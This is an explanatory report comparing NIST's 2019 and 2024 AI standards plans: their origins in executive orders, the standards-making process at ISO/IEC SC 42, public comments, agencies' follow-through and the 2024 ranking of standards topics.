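# NIST's 2019 and 2024 AI standards plans: what changed between them, how they were received and what became of them

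## How AI standards are made in the United States, and why NIST wrote two plans

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, has published two plans for American work on artificial intelligence (AI) standards. In the first, ordered by President Trump and published on 9 August 2019, NIST advised federal agencies on how to take part in writing such standards. In the second, ordered by President Biden and published on 26 July 2024, it also addressed companies, universities and civil society groups, and focused on their dealings with other countries. Neither plan has legal force. Private organisations write most of the standards that American industry uses, and NIST cannot make anyone write or follow one, so it used both plans to try to influence work it does not control.

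### What counts as a standard

NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) and *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) both use the same definition of a standard. It is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for people to use repeatedly, and a recognised body must have approved it after the participants reached consensus. The definition comes from a vocabulary guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Specialists call this a documentary standard to distinguish it from measurement standards, which are often physical objects.

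The definition excludes many things that people loosely call standards, such as a company's internal policy or a benchmark that researchers favour. It also excludes NIST's own guidelines, because guidance becomes a standard only when a recognised body has agreed on it. Agencies regularly publish voluntary guidance for private firms, as NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of webinar slides from 2026, shows.

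AI standards also serve a different purpose from standards in fields such as telecommunications. Two phones need a common protocol to connect, but an AI system usually works without one, which is why NIST wrote in 2024 that AI standards tend to have a "trailing edge" function. They come after a technology is already in use and help people agree on terms, on how an organisation should govern its systems, and on how to measure those systems comparably. They can be horizontal, applying across industries, or vertical, written for one sector such as health care or transport.

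### From research to certification: the case of ISO/IEC 42001

The main international forum for horizontal AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee that ISO and IEC set up in October 2017. One of its best-known standards is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers AI management systems: the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to keep control of its AI. The standard applies to the organisation rather than its products, so a company can meet it without its model reaching a particular score on any test.

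Well before anyone drafts a standard, researchers run experiments and pilot projects to find out what is worth standardising, and committees often publish technical reports that survey a subject without setting requirements. SC 42 issued such reports on trustworthiness in 2020, bias in 2021 and ethical and societal concerns in 2022, all before 42001 came out. A committee that starts too early may standardise ideas that turn out to be wrong, but if it finishes late, the dominant firms may already have built around something else. NIST conceded in 2024 that existing procedures "may well struggle to keep up" with AI.

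The committee then drafts the standard. In ISO and IEC, a project moves from a proposal through working and committee drafts to a draft international standard, on which national members vote. Experts from companies, governments and universities argue over the text, and the committee has to settle objections as it goes. This takes years. When NIST listed SC 42's projects in August 2019, the committee's standard on AI concepts and terminology was a working draft, and SC 42 published it in 2022. Its guidance on risk management was still a proposal in 2019 and came out in 2023. NIST's list included no AI management system standard.

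After a standard is published, organisations usually decide for themselves whether to use it, and they often need help adopting it, such as implementation guides, datasets and testing tools. SC 42 has a separate project, 42003, for guidance on applying 42001. Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether an organisation that claims to follow a standard really does. For 42001, an outside auditor may examine the management system and issue a certificate. In June 2024, SC 42 had a draft standard, 42006, on requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

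The last stage is also the hardest to observe. NIST reported in 2024 that most standards bodies do not track what happens to a standard after they publish it, though many would like to. Downloads and sales give some indication of interest, but a firm can buy 42001 and never use it.

### Private bodies lead, and agencies take part

Hundreds of standards bodies are based in the United States. Most are private, and most do no work on AI. Federal employees sit on their committees beside people from industry, universities and consumer groups. Congress gave this arrangement a legal basis in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. In its revised Circular A-119 (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to apply the act.

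Under the circular, an agency that needs a standard should use one from a voluntary consensus body rather than write its own, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. OMB gives three reasons: the government saves the cost of writing standards, industry gains an incentive to write ones that serve national needs, and agencies can draw on private expertise. OMB also stresses that agencies keep the flexibility to pursue their missions. ANSI's *Office of Management and Budget Releases Revised Circular A-119* (2016) describes the duty as an instruction to "consider" private standards whenever possible, which is weaker than OMB's own wording. The reporting duty remains in effect, and the Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) offers templates for the annual submissions that its offices make for reports to OMB.

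OMB identifies a voluntary consensus body by how it works. It looks for openness to participants on a non-discriminatory basis, enough balance that no single interest dominates, and due process, including an adequate record for resolving objections and appeals. An international committee can qualify on the same terms as an American one, wherever it has its headquarters. OMB encourages agencies that join these bodies to participate fully and as equals, including by voting and sharing in governance, but each agency decides how much its staff may participate. In exceptional cases, the government may lead or convene the work, and OMB issued separate principles for those cases in 2012.

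Three organisations matter most to an American participant in AI standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private body with no regulatory power. It coordinates the American standards community and represents the United States in ISO. It publishes the United States Standards Strategy, which dates from 2005, and updates it every five years. It also gathers views from its community. In May 2024, for example, ANSI (2024) submitted a coordinated response to NIST's draft of the second plan.

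Much of the drafting takes place in SC 42. In August 2019 NIST listed three published SC 42 documents, all about big data, and ten more under development. By June 2024 it counted 28 published projects and 33 in progress. Only three of the published projects and four of those in progress dealt with measurement, and none covered monitoring AI's effects on society after deployment. NIST regards the shortage of agreed measures as one reason process standards like 42001 have become so important. Without accepted methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), a committee can tell an organisation to manage a risk but can hardly say how small the risk must be.

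NIST does research that standards committees can build on, contributes comments and text during drafting, and produces tools for those who adopt the finished standard. NIST's 2026 slides list more than a dozen SC 42 projects with NIST contributions, including the guidance on applying 42001. They also list a NIST editor for a standard on reporting AI incidents. NIST describes itself as the "federal AI standards coordinator", meaning that it collects the needs and views of other agencies. It has no authority over what SC 42 adopts.

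Other governments have more control over standards than the US government does. NIST says the private sector has less control over technical content in the European Union and China than in the United States, and that some governments direct organisations to write particular standards and pay for national delegations. In Europe, the European Commission asked a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act by April 2025, on subjects from risk management to cybersecurity. Once the EU has referenced such a "harmonised" standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. However, the standards remain voluntary, and the Commission relies on the committee to write them. CEN is itself an association of national standards bodies, so the difference between Europe and the United States is more one of degree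 than NIST's term "top-down" suggests. By June 2024 the committee had adopted some ISO/IEC standards but published none of its own.

NIST warned in 2019 that without the right kind of American involvement, AI standards might "exclude or disadvantage" American companies and federal agencies. Earlier that year, in a Federal Register request for comments titled *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), NIST had asked, among other things, whether the government's approach, with its emphasis on private leadership, was adequate. It received 97 comments on the notice as a whole. In the plan that followed, NIST kept private leadership and called for a more active federal role within it.

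### What the two presidents ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on 11 February 2019. Most of the order concerns research funding, data, computing power, regulation and the workforce, but its principles and objectives also cover standards. In the objectives, Trump called for standards that minimise vulnerability to attack and reflect federal priorities such as public trust. In section 6(d), he gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 180 days to issue a plan for federal engagement in developing technical standards and related tools. The plan had to cover the government's priority needs, the standards organisations in which agencies should seek membership, and the opportunities and challenges for American leadership. It also had to be consistent with Circular A-119, so Trump was asking for more effort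 within the existing system rather than a new system. NIST held a workshop that drew more than 400 people, took comments on a draft, and submitted the plan one day before the deadline.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, had a wider aim. In section 11(b), he told the Secretary of Commerce to work with the State Department to prepare a coordinated effort with allies, partners and standards bodies, excluding military and intelligence matters (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary had 270 days to establish "a plan for global engagement on promoting and developing AI standards". Biden suggested that it cover terminology, data handling, the trustworthiness and verification of AI systems, and risk management. NIST published the plan on the 270th day. The Secretary then had 180 days to report to the President on the priority actions taken under it.

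Biden also required that the work be guided by two documents published in 2023, after NIST's first plan. One was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI. Congress had asked for such a framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* records. The AI RMF is guidance, not a standard in the sense above, but standards bodies have referred to it in their own documents, and NIST and others have mapped it against ISO/IEC texts in tables called crosswalks.

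The other was the National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology, a government-wide policy that covers AI among other technologies. The Biden administration reaffirmed in it that the private sector should lead and that standards should be voluntary and market-driven. The government would support that work through research, coordination, education and participation. The strategy also favored international standards over a patchwork of national ones. The two documents gave NIST a vocabulary for AI risk and a policy on how standards should be developed.

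Each plan lists four NIST authors. Elham Tabassi, Lisa Carnahan, Michael Hogan and Matthew Heyman wrote the 2019 plan, and Jesse Dunietz, Tabassi, Mark Latonero and Kamie Roberts wrote the 2024 plan. Tabassi, the only person on both lists, was also NIST's contact for the 2019 request for comments.

### What such a plan can and cannot do

In a plan of this kind, NIST can rank subjects by urgency, propose actions and suggest who should lead them. In 2019, NIST suggested that the Department of Commerce and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, lead in building up a staff trained in standards work. In 2024, it named suggested lead agencies in brackets after each proposed government action. The plans have some practical value because many agencies have a stake in AI and none is in charge of AI standards as a whole. An official who wants to send an engineer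 to SC 42 meetings can cite the plan when asking for the travel budget.

Both presidents made their orders "subject to the availability of appropriations", and neither order set aside money for standards work, so the funding has to come from elsewhere. The orders required the Secretary of Commerce to produce a plan, but they did not require other departments to carry out NIST's recommendations. NIST acknowledged in 2024 that many of its recommendations would depend on private-sector leadership, but no rule requires companies to send their experts to take part in standards work.

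These limits make it hard to isolate a plan's effect. SC 42 existed before the first plan and sets its own programme, so NIST cannot simply be credited with the growth of its catalogue between 2019 and 2024. A record of what agencies did because NIST had recommended it would be better evidence. Trump's order didn't require one for the 2019 plan, but Biden's required the report on priority actions for the 2024 plan. That report was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order.

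## The 2019 plan: its advice to federal agencies and how much was carried out

NIST wrote the 2019 plan for officials who had to decide whether their agency should work on AI standards, and if so, which ones. It surveys the subjects that needed standards, sets out a procedure for choosing where to get involved, and recommends 18 actions.

### Which subjects were ready for standards

NIST divided AI standards into nine areas: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interaction, metrics, networking, performance testing and reporting, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. It judged the first six ready for standards work, along with standards for particular industries. It considered safety, risk management, and parts of trustworthiness, such as explainability and security, to be at an early stage, and wanted more research to give them a technical basis. The 2024 plan sorted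 subjects into tiers instead.

NIST also marked whether each area already had standards available. Eight of the nine did, all except trustworthiness. The eight included safety and risk management, despite the judgement that they were immature, because NIST counted general information technology standards that also apply to AI. Its example for risk management was ISO/IEC 27005, an information security standard.

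NIST put three more subjects in a separate table of "non-technical" standards, for different reasons: societal and ethical considerations, governance, and privacy. Commenters broadly agreed that ethics should figure in AI standards, but NIST thought it unclear how, and doubted that there was yet a sufficient scientific and technical basis. It wanted wide agreement on principles first, such as those that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had just adopted, and it wanted specialists in law and ethics to deal with such questions. It pointed out that existing standards for running an organisation's IT also apply to AI governance, and that privacy standards often cover everything an organisation does with personal data, with or without AI. NIST still thought all three kinds of standard could inform policymakers and people making decisions about AI.

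The distinction between technical and non-technical standards is hard to apply consistently. NIST's example of an ethics standard came from a series of projects at IEEE, the engineers' association, and the same series includes a project on algorithmic bias, which engineers can at least partly measure. NIST itself listed "objectivity" under trustworthiness, which it treated as technical. ISO/IEC 42001, the later standard on AI management systems, would probably have counted as governance and therefore as non-technical.

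### How an agency was to choose

An agency could get involved in developing standards at four levels. The lowest is monitoring, which means its staff follow a committee's work. Participating means commenting on drafts and making other contributions, perhaps as an observer on the committee. Influencing requires closer relationships with the main companies and foreign participants, and includes informal discussion as well as formal input. Leading means convening a group, editing a standard, acting as liaison between committees or sitting on a standards body's board.

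Trump's order asked NIST to identify the standards bodies that agencies should join. NIST listed many bodies and their projects in an appendix but singled none out, because federal policy leaves that choice to each agency and new initiatives keep appearing. Instead, it gave agencies criteria for choosing. They should favour work that is open, inclusive and based on consensus, and that leads to standards usable around the world. They should also prefer requirements that state the result a system must achieve over those that prescribe its design.

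The procedure has five steps. NIST praised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Transportation for thinking ahead about AI, though it did not take either of them through the steps. For the FDA, they might have gone like this:

1. *Identify how AI bears on the agency's mission.* The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2019 it was considering rules for the whole life of a product, so that software could keep learning from real-world use while remaining safe and effective.
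2. *Know the law and policy on standards.* Under OMB's Circular A-119, the FDA should normally use a suitable private standard rather than write its own.
3. *Look for existing standards and gaps.* NIST's appendix listed two IEEE projects on medical AI, one about managing the quality of datasets and one about terms for evaluating a device's performance and safety. The Consumer Technology Association was working on trustworthiness in health care, and the International Telecommunication Union had a group on AI for health. All of this was unfinished.
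4. *Use appropriate standards where they exist.* General standards, for example on information security, could cover some needs. No title in the appendix dealt specifically with a medical device that changes after approval.
5. *Help develop what is missing.* The FDA would first look for agencies with similar needs, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals. It would then pick a level of involvement for each project. It might monitor the telecommunication group, comment on the consumer association's draft and offer an editor for the IEEE project on evaluation, since its own reviewers would need those terms. Finally, it would have to find, train and free up the staff.

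### The 18 actions and who was to lead them

NIST grouped its recommendations under four headings. The first covered knowledge and coordination. Under it, NIST wanted a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, to name a standards coordinator. It wanted OMB to remind agencies of existing policy on standards, and the Department of Commerce and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to build up a trained staff with a career path that rewarded standards work. It also asked agencies to reuse established standards and to stay flexible when citing standards in regulations and purchases.

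The second group of actions was research into how committees could build trustworthiness into standards. NIST suggested that Commerce, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other research funders lead it. In the third group, on partnerships with the private sector, NIST wanted more federal participation in selected committees, support for open-source projects, wider access to government data, and more benchmarks and testbeds. Commerce would lead on benchmarks and share responsibility with NSF for interdisciplinary research on ethics. In the fourth group, Commerce, the State Department and the Justice Department would exchange information with like-minded countries and track foreign governments' strategies, and agencies would promote American priorities in standards work abroad.

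NIST suggested lead agencies for ten of the 18 actions and set no deadlines. It suggested no lead for increasing participation in committees, which was arguably the plan's main purpose. For actions without a lead, NIST expected every agency with AI needs to consider what it could contribute.

### What commenters wanted and what NIST changed

NIST requested information in May 2019 and extended the end-of-month deadline by ten days because several parties had trouble meeting it. It quoted two respondents at length in the plan. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that standards help developers design systems and help everyone else compare them. If a law requires transparency in judicial decisions, for instance, nobody can check whether an AI system complies until someone has defined transparency and found a way to measure it. IEEE wanted standards to come from several kinds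 of organisation, with formal bodies providing stability, consortia keeping up with rapid change and open-source projects involving the wider community.

NIST published a draft on 2 July and allowed 17 days for comments. In *Respond to NIST's Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Standards Development* (2019), ANSI asked its community to respond. More than 40 organisations commented on the draft, according to Inside Global Tech's *NIST Releases Its Plan to Develop AI Standards* (2019). NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 entries, including some from individuals. Most came from companies and trade associations, and at least seven came from federal agencies or their employees. The list does not include ANSI, the Center for Data Innovation or any civil liberties or consumer group.

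Commenters who addressed the plan as a whole were generally friendly. *Comment on NIST Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Standards Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called the draft a welcome step and backed its call for research on trustworthiness. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, supported NIST's reliance on private standards bodies but questioned the idea of national leadership. Its *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards and Related Tools"* (2019) argued that nobody should treat standardisation as "a venue for achieving national advantage". ITI saw leadership as winning agreement and producing good standards that people adopt, regardless of how many participants or chairs a country has. NIST kept the title "U.S. Leadership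 in AI" and the advice to champion American priorities.

Several changes in the final text closely match Microsoft's comments on the draft, submitted on a NIST form titled *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019). Microsoft warned that engineering standards could "over‐reach" into ethical matters and proposed leaving these to people trained in law and ethics. NIST classed ethics, governance and privacy standards as "additional" in the draft but "non-technical" in the final version, which also included the point about legal and ethical training almost word for word. NIST also adopted Microsoft's point that existing governance standards apply to AI.

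The main civil society comment came from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), with support from researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The three organisations proposed a sentence saying that standards should help AI systems work robustly, securely and safely throughout their life cycles, and NIST added it word for word. NIST also accepted their proposal to add security to the things that testing methods should cover.

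The groups had less success on risk and ethics. NIST had written in the draft that system owners ultimately decide which risks to accept, and the groups wanted that sentence removed because an owner's decision can endanger other people. Makers of autonomous vehicles, for example, already have to follow rules that others set. NIST kept the sentence and added that owners and users decide "within existing regulations and policies". That answers the legal part of the objection, but people the system could endanger, such as pedestrians, still have no part in the decision. The groups also opposed tying ethics closely to the level of risk, since this could suggest that low-risk systems need little ethical attention. NIST kept the link and described risk in more detail.

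The three groups also wanted fairness and accountability included among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In Day and Ashlock's comments for the General Services Administration, Day asked whether the standards should treat fairness "in a more robust way". NIST added accountability and objectivity to the list, but left out fairness and removed privacy.

Several other commenters asked for practical changes. Ponikvar (2019) pointed out that the procedure had no step for choosing a level of involvement and proposed wording for one, which NIST added. Soper (2019), of the Defense Intelligence Agency, asked NIST to add a missing IEEE ethics project to the appendix. IEEE (2019) asked for that project and six others, and NIST listed all seven. Clouse (2019) objected to the column heading "Available" because readers might conclude that further work was a low priority. NIST kept the heading but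 added a note that the existing standards would probably need revision and expansion.

ITI asked for a change to the fifth step, and the final plan made it: agencies would also help modify standards that only partly met their needs. NIST did not adopt ITI's larger request, a coordination board with members from all relevant agencies. It did add the career path for standards staff, which was absent from the draft. A match between a comment and the final plan does not prove that the comment caused the change, since others may have made the same point.

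### What agencies had done by March 2022

In its report on the 2021 appropriations bill, a House committee asked for an account of the steps taken on the plan and directed NIST to develop the career path. The committee wanted an answer within 180 days of the act's passage, which came in December 2020, but NIST's *A Report to Congress* is dated 1 March 2022, about eight months after the deadline.

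The coordinator role is the clearest example of a recommendation carried out as written. The White House subcommittee created it and chose Elham Tabassi, who had helped write the plan and was then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. A coordination working group followed in April 2021, under the charter of an existing interagency committee on standards policy. Its members, from across the government, share information about their agencies' needs and try to coordinate American positions on draft standards. The group, renamed in 2026, does much of what ITI had wanted from a board.

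Tabassi's questionnaire to agencies produced the most useful evidence in the report. Nearly all the agencies considered AI relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was "minimal". Some saw value in doing more but lacked the resources. Agencies consistently said they needed senior leaders to support the work, and several expected their own operational needs to drive it, which makes a common programme difficult. NIST had an incentive to present its plan as a success, so this unflattering finding is more credible than the lists of achievements around it. But NIST gave no earlier figures, so participation may have grown from an even lower level.

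The career path was unfinished. NIST was working with OPM on a federal job category for AI, and several departments were reviewing how to recruit and train people. A month later, NIST's summary web page, *AI Standards*, said agencies were still "reviewing options". NIST had strengthened its own staff, though. Its *Plan for Federal AI Standards Engagement* announced a new post of associate director for IT standardization.

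The ratings below are a judgement based on the evidence NIST gave Congress, since NIST did not grade the 18 actions itself. "Not shown" means that NIST gave no clear example, so an agency may still have acted.

| Action recommended in 2019 | Evidence by March 2022 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordination** | | |
| Name a standards coordinator | Tabassi in post; working group active | Done |
| Reuse existing standards; reinforce federal policy; stay flexible in regulation and purchasing (three actions) | No specific steps | Not shown |
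| Train staff and create a career path | Job category in preparation | Partly done |
| **Research** | | |
| Fund research that supports standards | NIST work on explainability, bias and security; NSF institutes | Done |
| Develop metrics and datasets | Reports and workshops, but no metric on its way to a standard | Partly done |
| Study risk management | Proposal for managing bias | Partly done |
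| Identify research needs | Workshops, including one on measurement in June 2021 | Done |
| **Partnerships** | | |
| Participate more in selected committees | Survey found participation "minimal" | Not shown |
| Advance open-source and similar models | No standards project named | Not shown |
| Open up federal data | Data-sharing workshop; health research grants | Partly done |
| Promote benchmarks | Discussion of needs and methods | Partly done |
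| Support challenge problems and testbeds | Feasibility work on vehicles and health care | Partly done |
| Study ethics across disciplines | NSF grants with Amazon and the Partnership on AI | Done |
| **International work** | | |
| Promote American priorities in standards bodies | No committee or standard named | Not shown |
| Exchange information with like-minded countries | Talks with the United Kingdom; Global Partnership on AI | Done |
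| Track foreign strategies | Study of China's role still to begin | Not shown |

Five of the actions count as done, six as partly done and seven as not shown to have been carried out. Most of the finished actions involve research and discussion, which agencies with research budgets could fit into their normal work. The evidence is weakest for work in standards committees. NIST described no case in which an agency joined a committee or changed a standard because of the plan.

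Some of the listed achievements cannot be effects of the plan. NIST told Congress about the American role in developing the OECD's AI principles, but OECD members had adopted them before the plan came out in August 2019, and NIST mentioned this in the plan. NSF launched its programme of AI research institutes in October 2019, only two months after the plan, so it had presumably started preparing the programme before the plan came out.

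### What Congress ordered separately

Congress gave NIST duties of its own in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. According to NIST's summary, it must advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI and support a framework for reducing risk. It must also support technical standards and guidelines for promoting trustworthy systems and for testing training data and applications for bias. A separate provision authorises NIST to help develop voluntary consensus standards, including international ones. These duties remain until Congress changes them, whereas a president can revoke an executive order.

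Congress also told NIST to define the properties of trustworthy AI in the risk framework that became the AI RMF. The list in the act includes fairness and bias, which NIST had left out of its own list in 2019. In the same act, Congress gave NSF's institutes a legal basis and asked for the State Department's plan for standards partnerships with allies. NIST helped prepare that plan in March 2021 and counted it as progress on the fourth recommendation.

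NIST would have had to write the risk framework even without the 2019 plan, because the act required it. It is less clear whether the plan led to NIST's work on bias. NIST held workshops on trustworthiness and bias in August 2020, months before the act became law. The plan may have encouraged them, or they may have come out of NIST's existing research. The career path was still incomplete in 2022, although both the plan and the House committee had supported it.

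That leaves the coordinator and the working group as the most likely effects of the plan. The subcommittee gave the coordinator almost exactly the duties NIST had set out in 2019, and NIST cited no statute for the role. But agencies might have set up something similar anyway, because ITI was already asking for a coordination board that summer and the interagency committee that houses the working group already existed.

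## The 2024 plan: what moved since 2019 and what commenters wanted

By 2024 the government had an AI standards coordinator and a working group, and SC 42 had a growing catalogue of standards, but it was still unclear which subjects most needed standards next. In *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, Helen Toner of CSET told Miller (2024) that people had been calling for AI standards for years without making clear what they wanted to standardise. She found NIST's April 2024 draft useful because it listed specific topics and gave each something like a readiness level.

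### Four criteria and three tiers

NIST ranked topics by four criteria:

1. *Need.* Experts and other interested parties have identified a well-defined and widely recognised need for an international standard.
2. *Global involvement.* Participation from around the world would make the standard substantially faster, better, more relevant or more widely used.
3. *Timing.* An early standard would have much more impact than a late one, for example because other standards will build on it.
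4. *Scientific basis.* Enough research exists to write a technically sound standard, or researchers can extend what exists.

Terminology does well on all four. SC 42's vocabulary standard dates from 2022, and people still use terms such as "red-teaming", "fine-tuning" and "openness" differently. The OECD and a joint US-EU council have already done much of the groundwork. Almost every other AI standard, and many laws, will rely on the definitions.

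NIST applied the four criteria without scores or weights, so another agency could use the same criteria and produce a different ranking. NIST said the field needed a more rigorous way to judge readiness.

The top tier is for topics that NIST considered urgent and ready. The second is for topics that need more scientific work or have to wait for other standards. Conformity assessment is in the second tier, for instance, because auditors can't check compliance with a standard until it has been written. The third tier is for topics that need significant foundational research.

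NIST put each topic in a single tier even when parts of it were at different stages. A topic could enter the top tier if at least one part had a strong scientific basis, so other parts of a top-tier topic may not be ready.

The table compares the July 2024 ranking with the 2019 plan. The match is approximate because NIST divided the subjects differently in the two plans.

| Topic in 2024 | Treatment in 2019 | Change |
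|---|---|---|
| **Urgent and ready** | | |
| Terminology | Ready | None |
| Measurement methods and metrics | Metrics and performance testing both ready | None overall |
| Origins of digital content | Not an area | New |
| Risk-based management | Early stage | Up |
| Security and privacy | Security at an early stage; privacy "non-technical" | Up |
| Transparency between developers, deployers and users | No separate area | New as a topic |
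| Training data practices | Data and knowledge ready | Narrower |
| Incident response and recovery | Not an area | New |
| **More scientific work or maturity needed** | | |
| Resource consumption, including energy | Not an area | New |
| Conformity assessment | Mentioned under testing tools | New as a topic |
| Datasets for testing | Listed as a tool to support standards | New as a topic |
| **Foundational work needed** | | |
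| Interpretability and explainability | Explainability at an early stage | None |
| Human-AI configuration | Human interaction ready | Down |
| Hardware performance and resource use | Hardware mentioned under metrics | New as a topic |
| **No separate topic in 2024** | | |
| Networking | Ready | Dropped |
| Safety | Early stage | Dropped |
| Societal and ethical considerations | "Non-technical" | Now a desired quality of all standards |
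| Governance | "Non-technical" | Partly covered by risk management |

The rise of risk management is the easiest change to explain, since by 2024 committees could build on SC 42's guidance on the subject, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's own AI RMF, all published in 2023. Organisations still lacked a good way to decide how much risk to tolerate, and NIST wanted more research on that.

NIST rated human interaction as ready in 2019 and put it in the lowest tier in 2024, but it had changed what the topic covered, so the lower rating doesn't show that knowledge of usability had declined. In 2019 NIST defined the topic as usability and accessibility, with which designers of ordinary software had long experience. In 2024 "human-AI configuration" meant arranging people, AI systems and organisations so that they make good decisions together. A hospital, for example, would need to know whether doctors who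 use a diagnostic system do better than doctors or the system alone, and whether they trust it too much. That requires measures of performance, bias and trust in the combined team.

Explainability stayed at an early stage for a different reason. Researchers had proposed many techniques for showing how a system reaches its decisions, but NIST saw a significant gap in the evidence on how useful these are and for what purposes. It suggested that committees also consider whether testing and transparency could bring similar benefits.

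Of the new topics, incident response moved furthest during the drafting. NIST put it in the second tier in April, according to the topic list in JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*, and raised it to the top tier in July. Some organisations already had incident response plans, cybersecurity offered a model, and the OECD had worked on what counts as an AI incident. Energy use stayed in the second tier. Researchers had tried various ways of measuring it but had not settled on a standard method.

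NIST dropped networking from the ranking without saying why. In 2019 it had given an IEEE document on wireless communication between vehicles as its example, and had noted that communications standards were well established and often came from other technologies. AI systems often need no common protocol, but in 2024 NIST left open the possibility that standards might prove important for connecting to models or for plug-ins that work with several language models. The International Telecommunication Union was still working on AI and networks, but mainly on using AI to run telecommunications more efficiently. NIST probably dropped networking because it was not a pressing gap in AI standards, rather than because NIST had found it less mature.

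### Did the plan turn toward safety?

The 2024 plan was not necessarily a turn toward AI safety, although Biden's order had "safe" in its title and his administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST. NIST also discussed the draft with the institute's consortium of more than 280 organisations.

In the list of topics, by contrast, safety lost its separate place. It was one of the nine areas in 2019, although NIST considered it immature. The April 2024 draft had a top-tier topic on measuring and mitigating "risks and safety issues", according to JD Supra's list. By July NIST had dropped that topic, and most of what remained of it was in the entry on measurement. NIST said there that further work might be needed before committees could standardise red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), ways of measuring whether safeguards work, or the best tests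 for safety risks. NIST considered tests for bias and fairness more mature because it had already done much of the foundational work.

Some safety concerns appear under other headings, especially incident response, risk management and security, but the plan presents safety more as a reason for having standards than as a subject for the next ones. NIST was doing much of its work on the safety of advanced models elsewhere. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, described its programme in June 2024 in slides published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). The institute would test frontier models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security, and write guidance on testing and safeguards. That work could later supply material for standards.

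### Content provenance, a topic with one part ready

Some techniques within a top-tier topic can be readier for standards than others. In content provenance, for example, NIST judged that metadata recording might be mature enough for a standard, but it wanted accelerated study of watermarking and the detection of synthetic content.

A newspaper that receives a photograph may want to know where it came from. The camera or image generator can attach metadata recording how it made the picture, and editing software can add later changes. The newspaper's software can read this record only if manufacturers have agreed on its contents and format. Committees are used to settling such questions, and work on standards was already under way. A metadata standard can be useful even though anyone can remove the record and some files will arrive without one.

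A watermark is a signal in the content itself, such as an invisible pattern in the pixels. It may survive when the metadata is lost, but its value depends on how often it survives cropping, compression and deliberate removal. Detection is harder because the software has to infer from the picture alone whether AI made it. The software can miss synthetic pictures or wrongly flag real ones, and its accuracy may fall when a new generator appears.

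For these two techniques, a committee would need to specify how well a method must perform and how to test it. NIST therefore asked for assessments of effectiveness across different kinds of content, since a method that works on images may fail on text. It later proposed starting with common terms and methods for measuring the techniques' effectiveness, possibly in one of the "zero drafts" (preliminary texts) that it prepares for standards bodies.

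Industry comments on NIST's other drafts show why the distinction mattered. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) had long supported provenance work and agreed with the top tier of the standards plan. But in its comments on NIST's separate guidance on generative AI, it objected to the many recommended actions on provenance, arguing that NIST risked endorsing one imperfect approach before better ones had developed. BSA (2024), a software trade association, asked for research on making metadata and watermarks harder to remove.

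### From American priorities to global participation

In 2019, NIST recommended international work to serve "U.S. economic and national security needs", including exchanges with "like-minded countries". In 2024, it wanted standards that reflected the needs of people around the world and came from a global consensus. It also treated building stronger international relationships as a goal in its own right.

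Human rights had a prominent place in the 2024 plan. NIST acknowledged that countries disagree about which social concerns belong in AI standards, so it suggested starting from agreements they had already made, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also pointed to commitments by standards bodies, including ISO's guidance on social responsibility. NIST advised participants to reflect their existing commitments when drafting technical standards, but it did not propose any particular human rights requirement.

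NIST also gave practical reasons for involving low- and middle-income countries. They could gain a great deal from AI in farming and health care, but could also be especially vulnerable to job losses and AI-enabled crime. Many of the people NIST consulted worried that these countries were largely missing from standards work. NIST recommended translating important documents, improving access to paywalled standards, and training new participants. It also suggested a "roadshow" at AI conferences, where many experts know little about standards.

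The State Department had a suggested role in 11 of the 21 actions for the US government, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in three. One of those three was to use foreign assistance funds, together with other agencies, to help people in partner countries join standards bodies. Other actions suggested for the State Department included working with allies on shared principles and putting AI standards on the agenda of existing diplomatic talks.

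The contrast with 2019 is partly one of emphasis. In 2019 NIST already wanted standards that were globally relevant and did not discriminate against foreign products. In 2024 it still cared about American leadership and competitiveness and preferred to work through allies on some matters. The emphasis later moved back toward American leadership. In webinar slides from March 2026, NIST described its aim as ensuring that leadership and combating "adversaries' growing influence".

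NIST also addressed a wider audience, directing its 16 general recommendations to everyone in the United States with an interest in AI standards. For example, a company could give engineers time for committee work, and a university could do research needed for a future standard. The plan listed the 21 government actions separately, each with a suggested lead. Increasing participation in committees had no lead in 2019, but NIST now suggested itself, the Department of Homeland Security and the FDA. As in 2019, it set no deadlines for individual actions.

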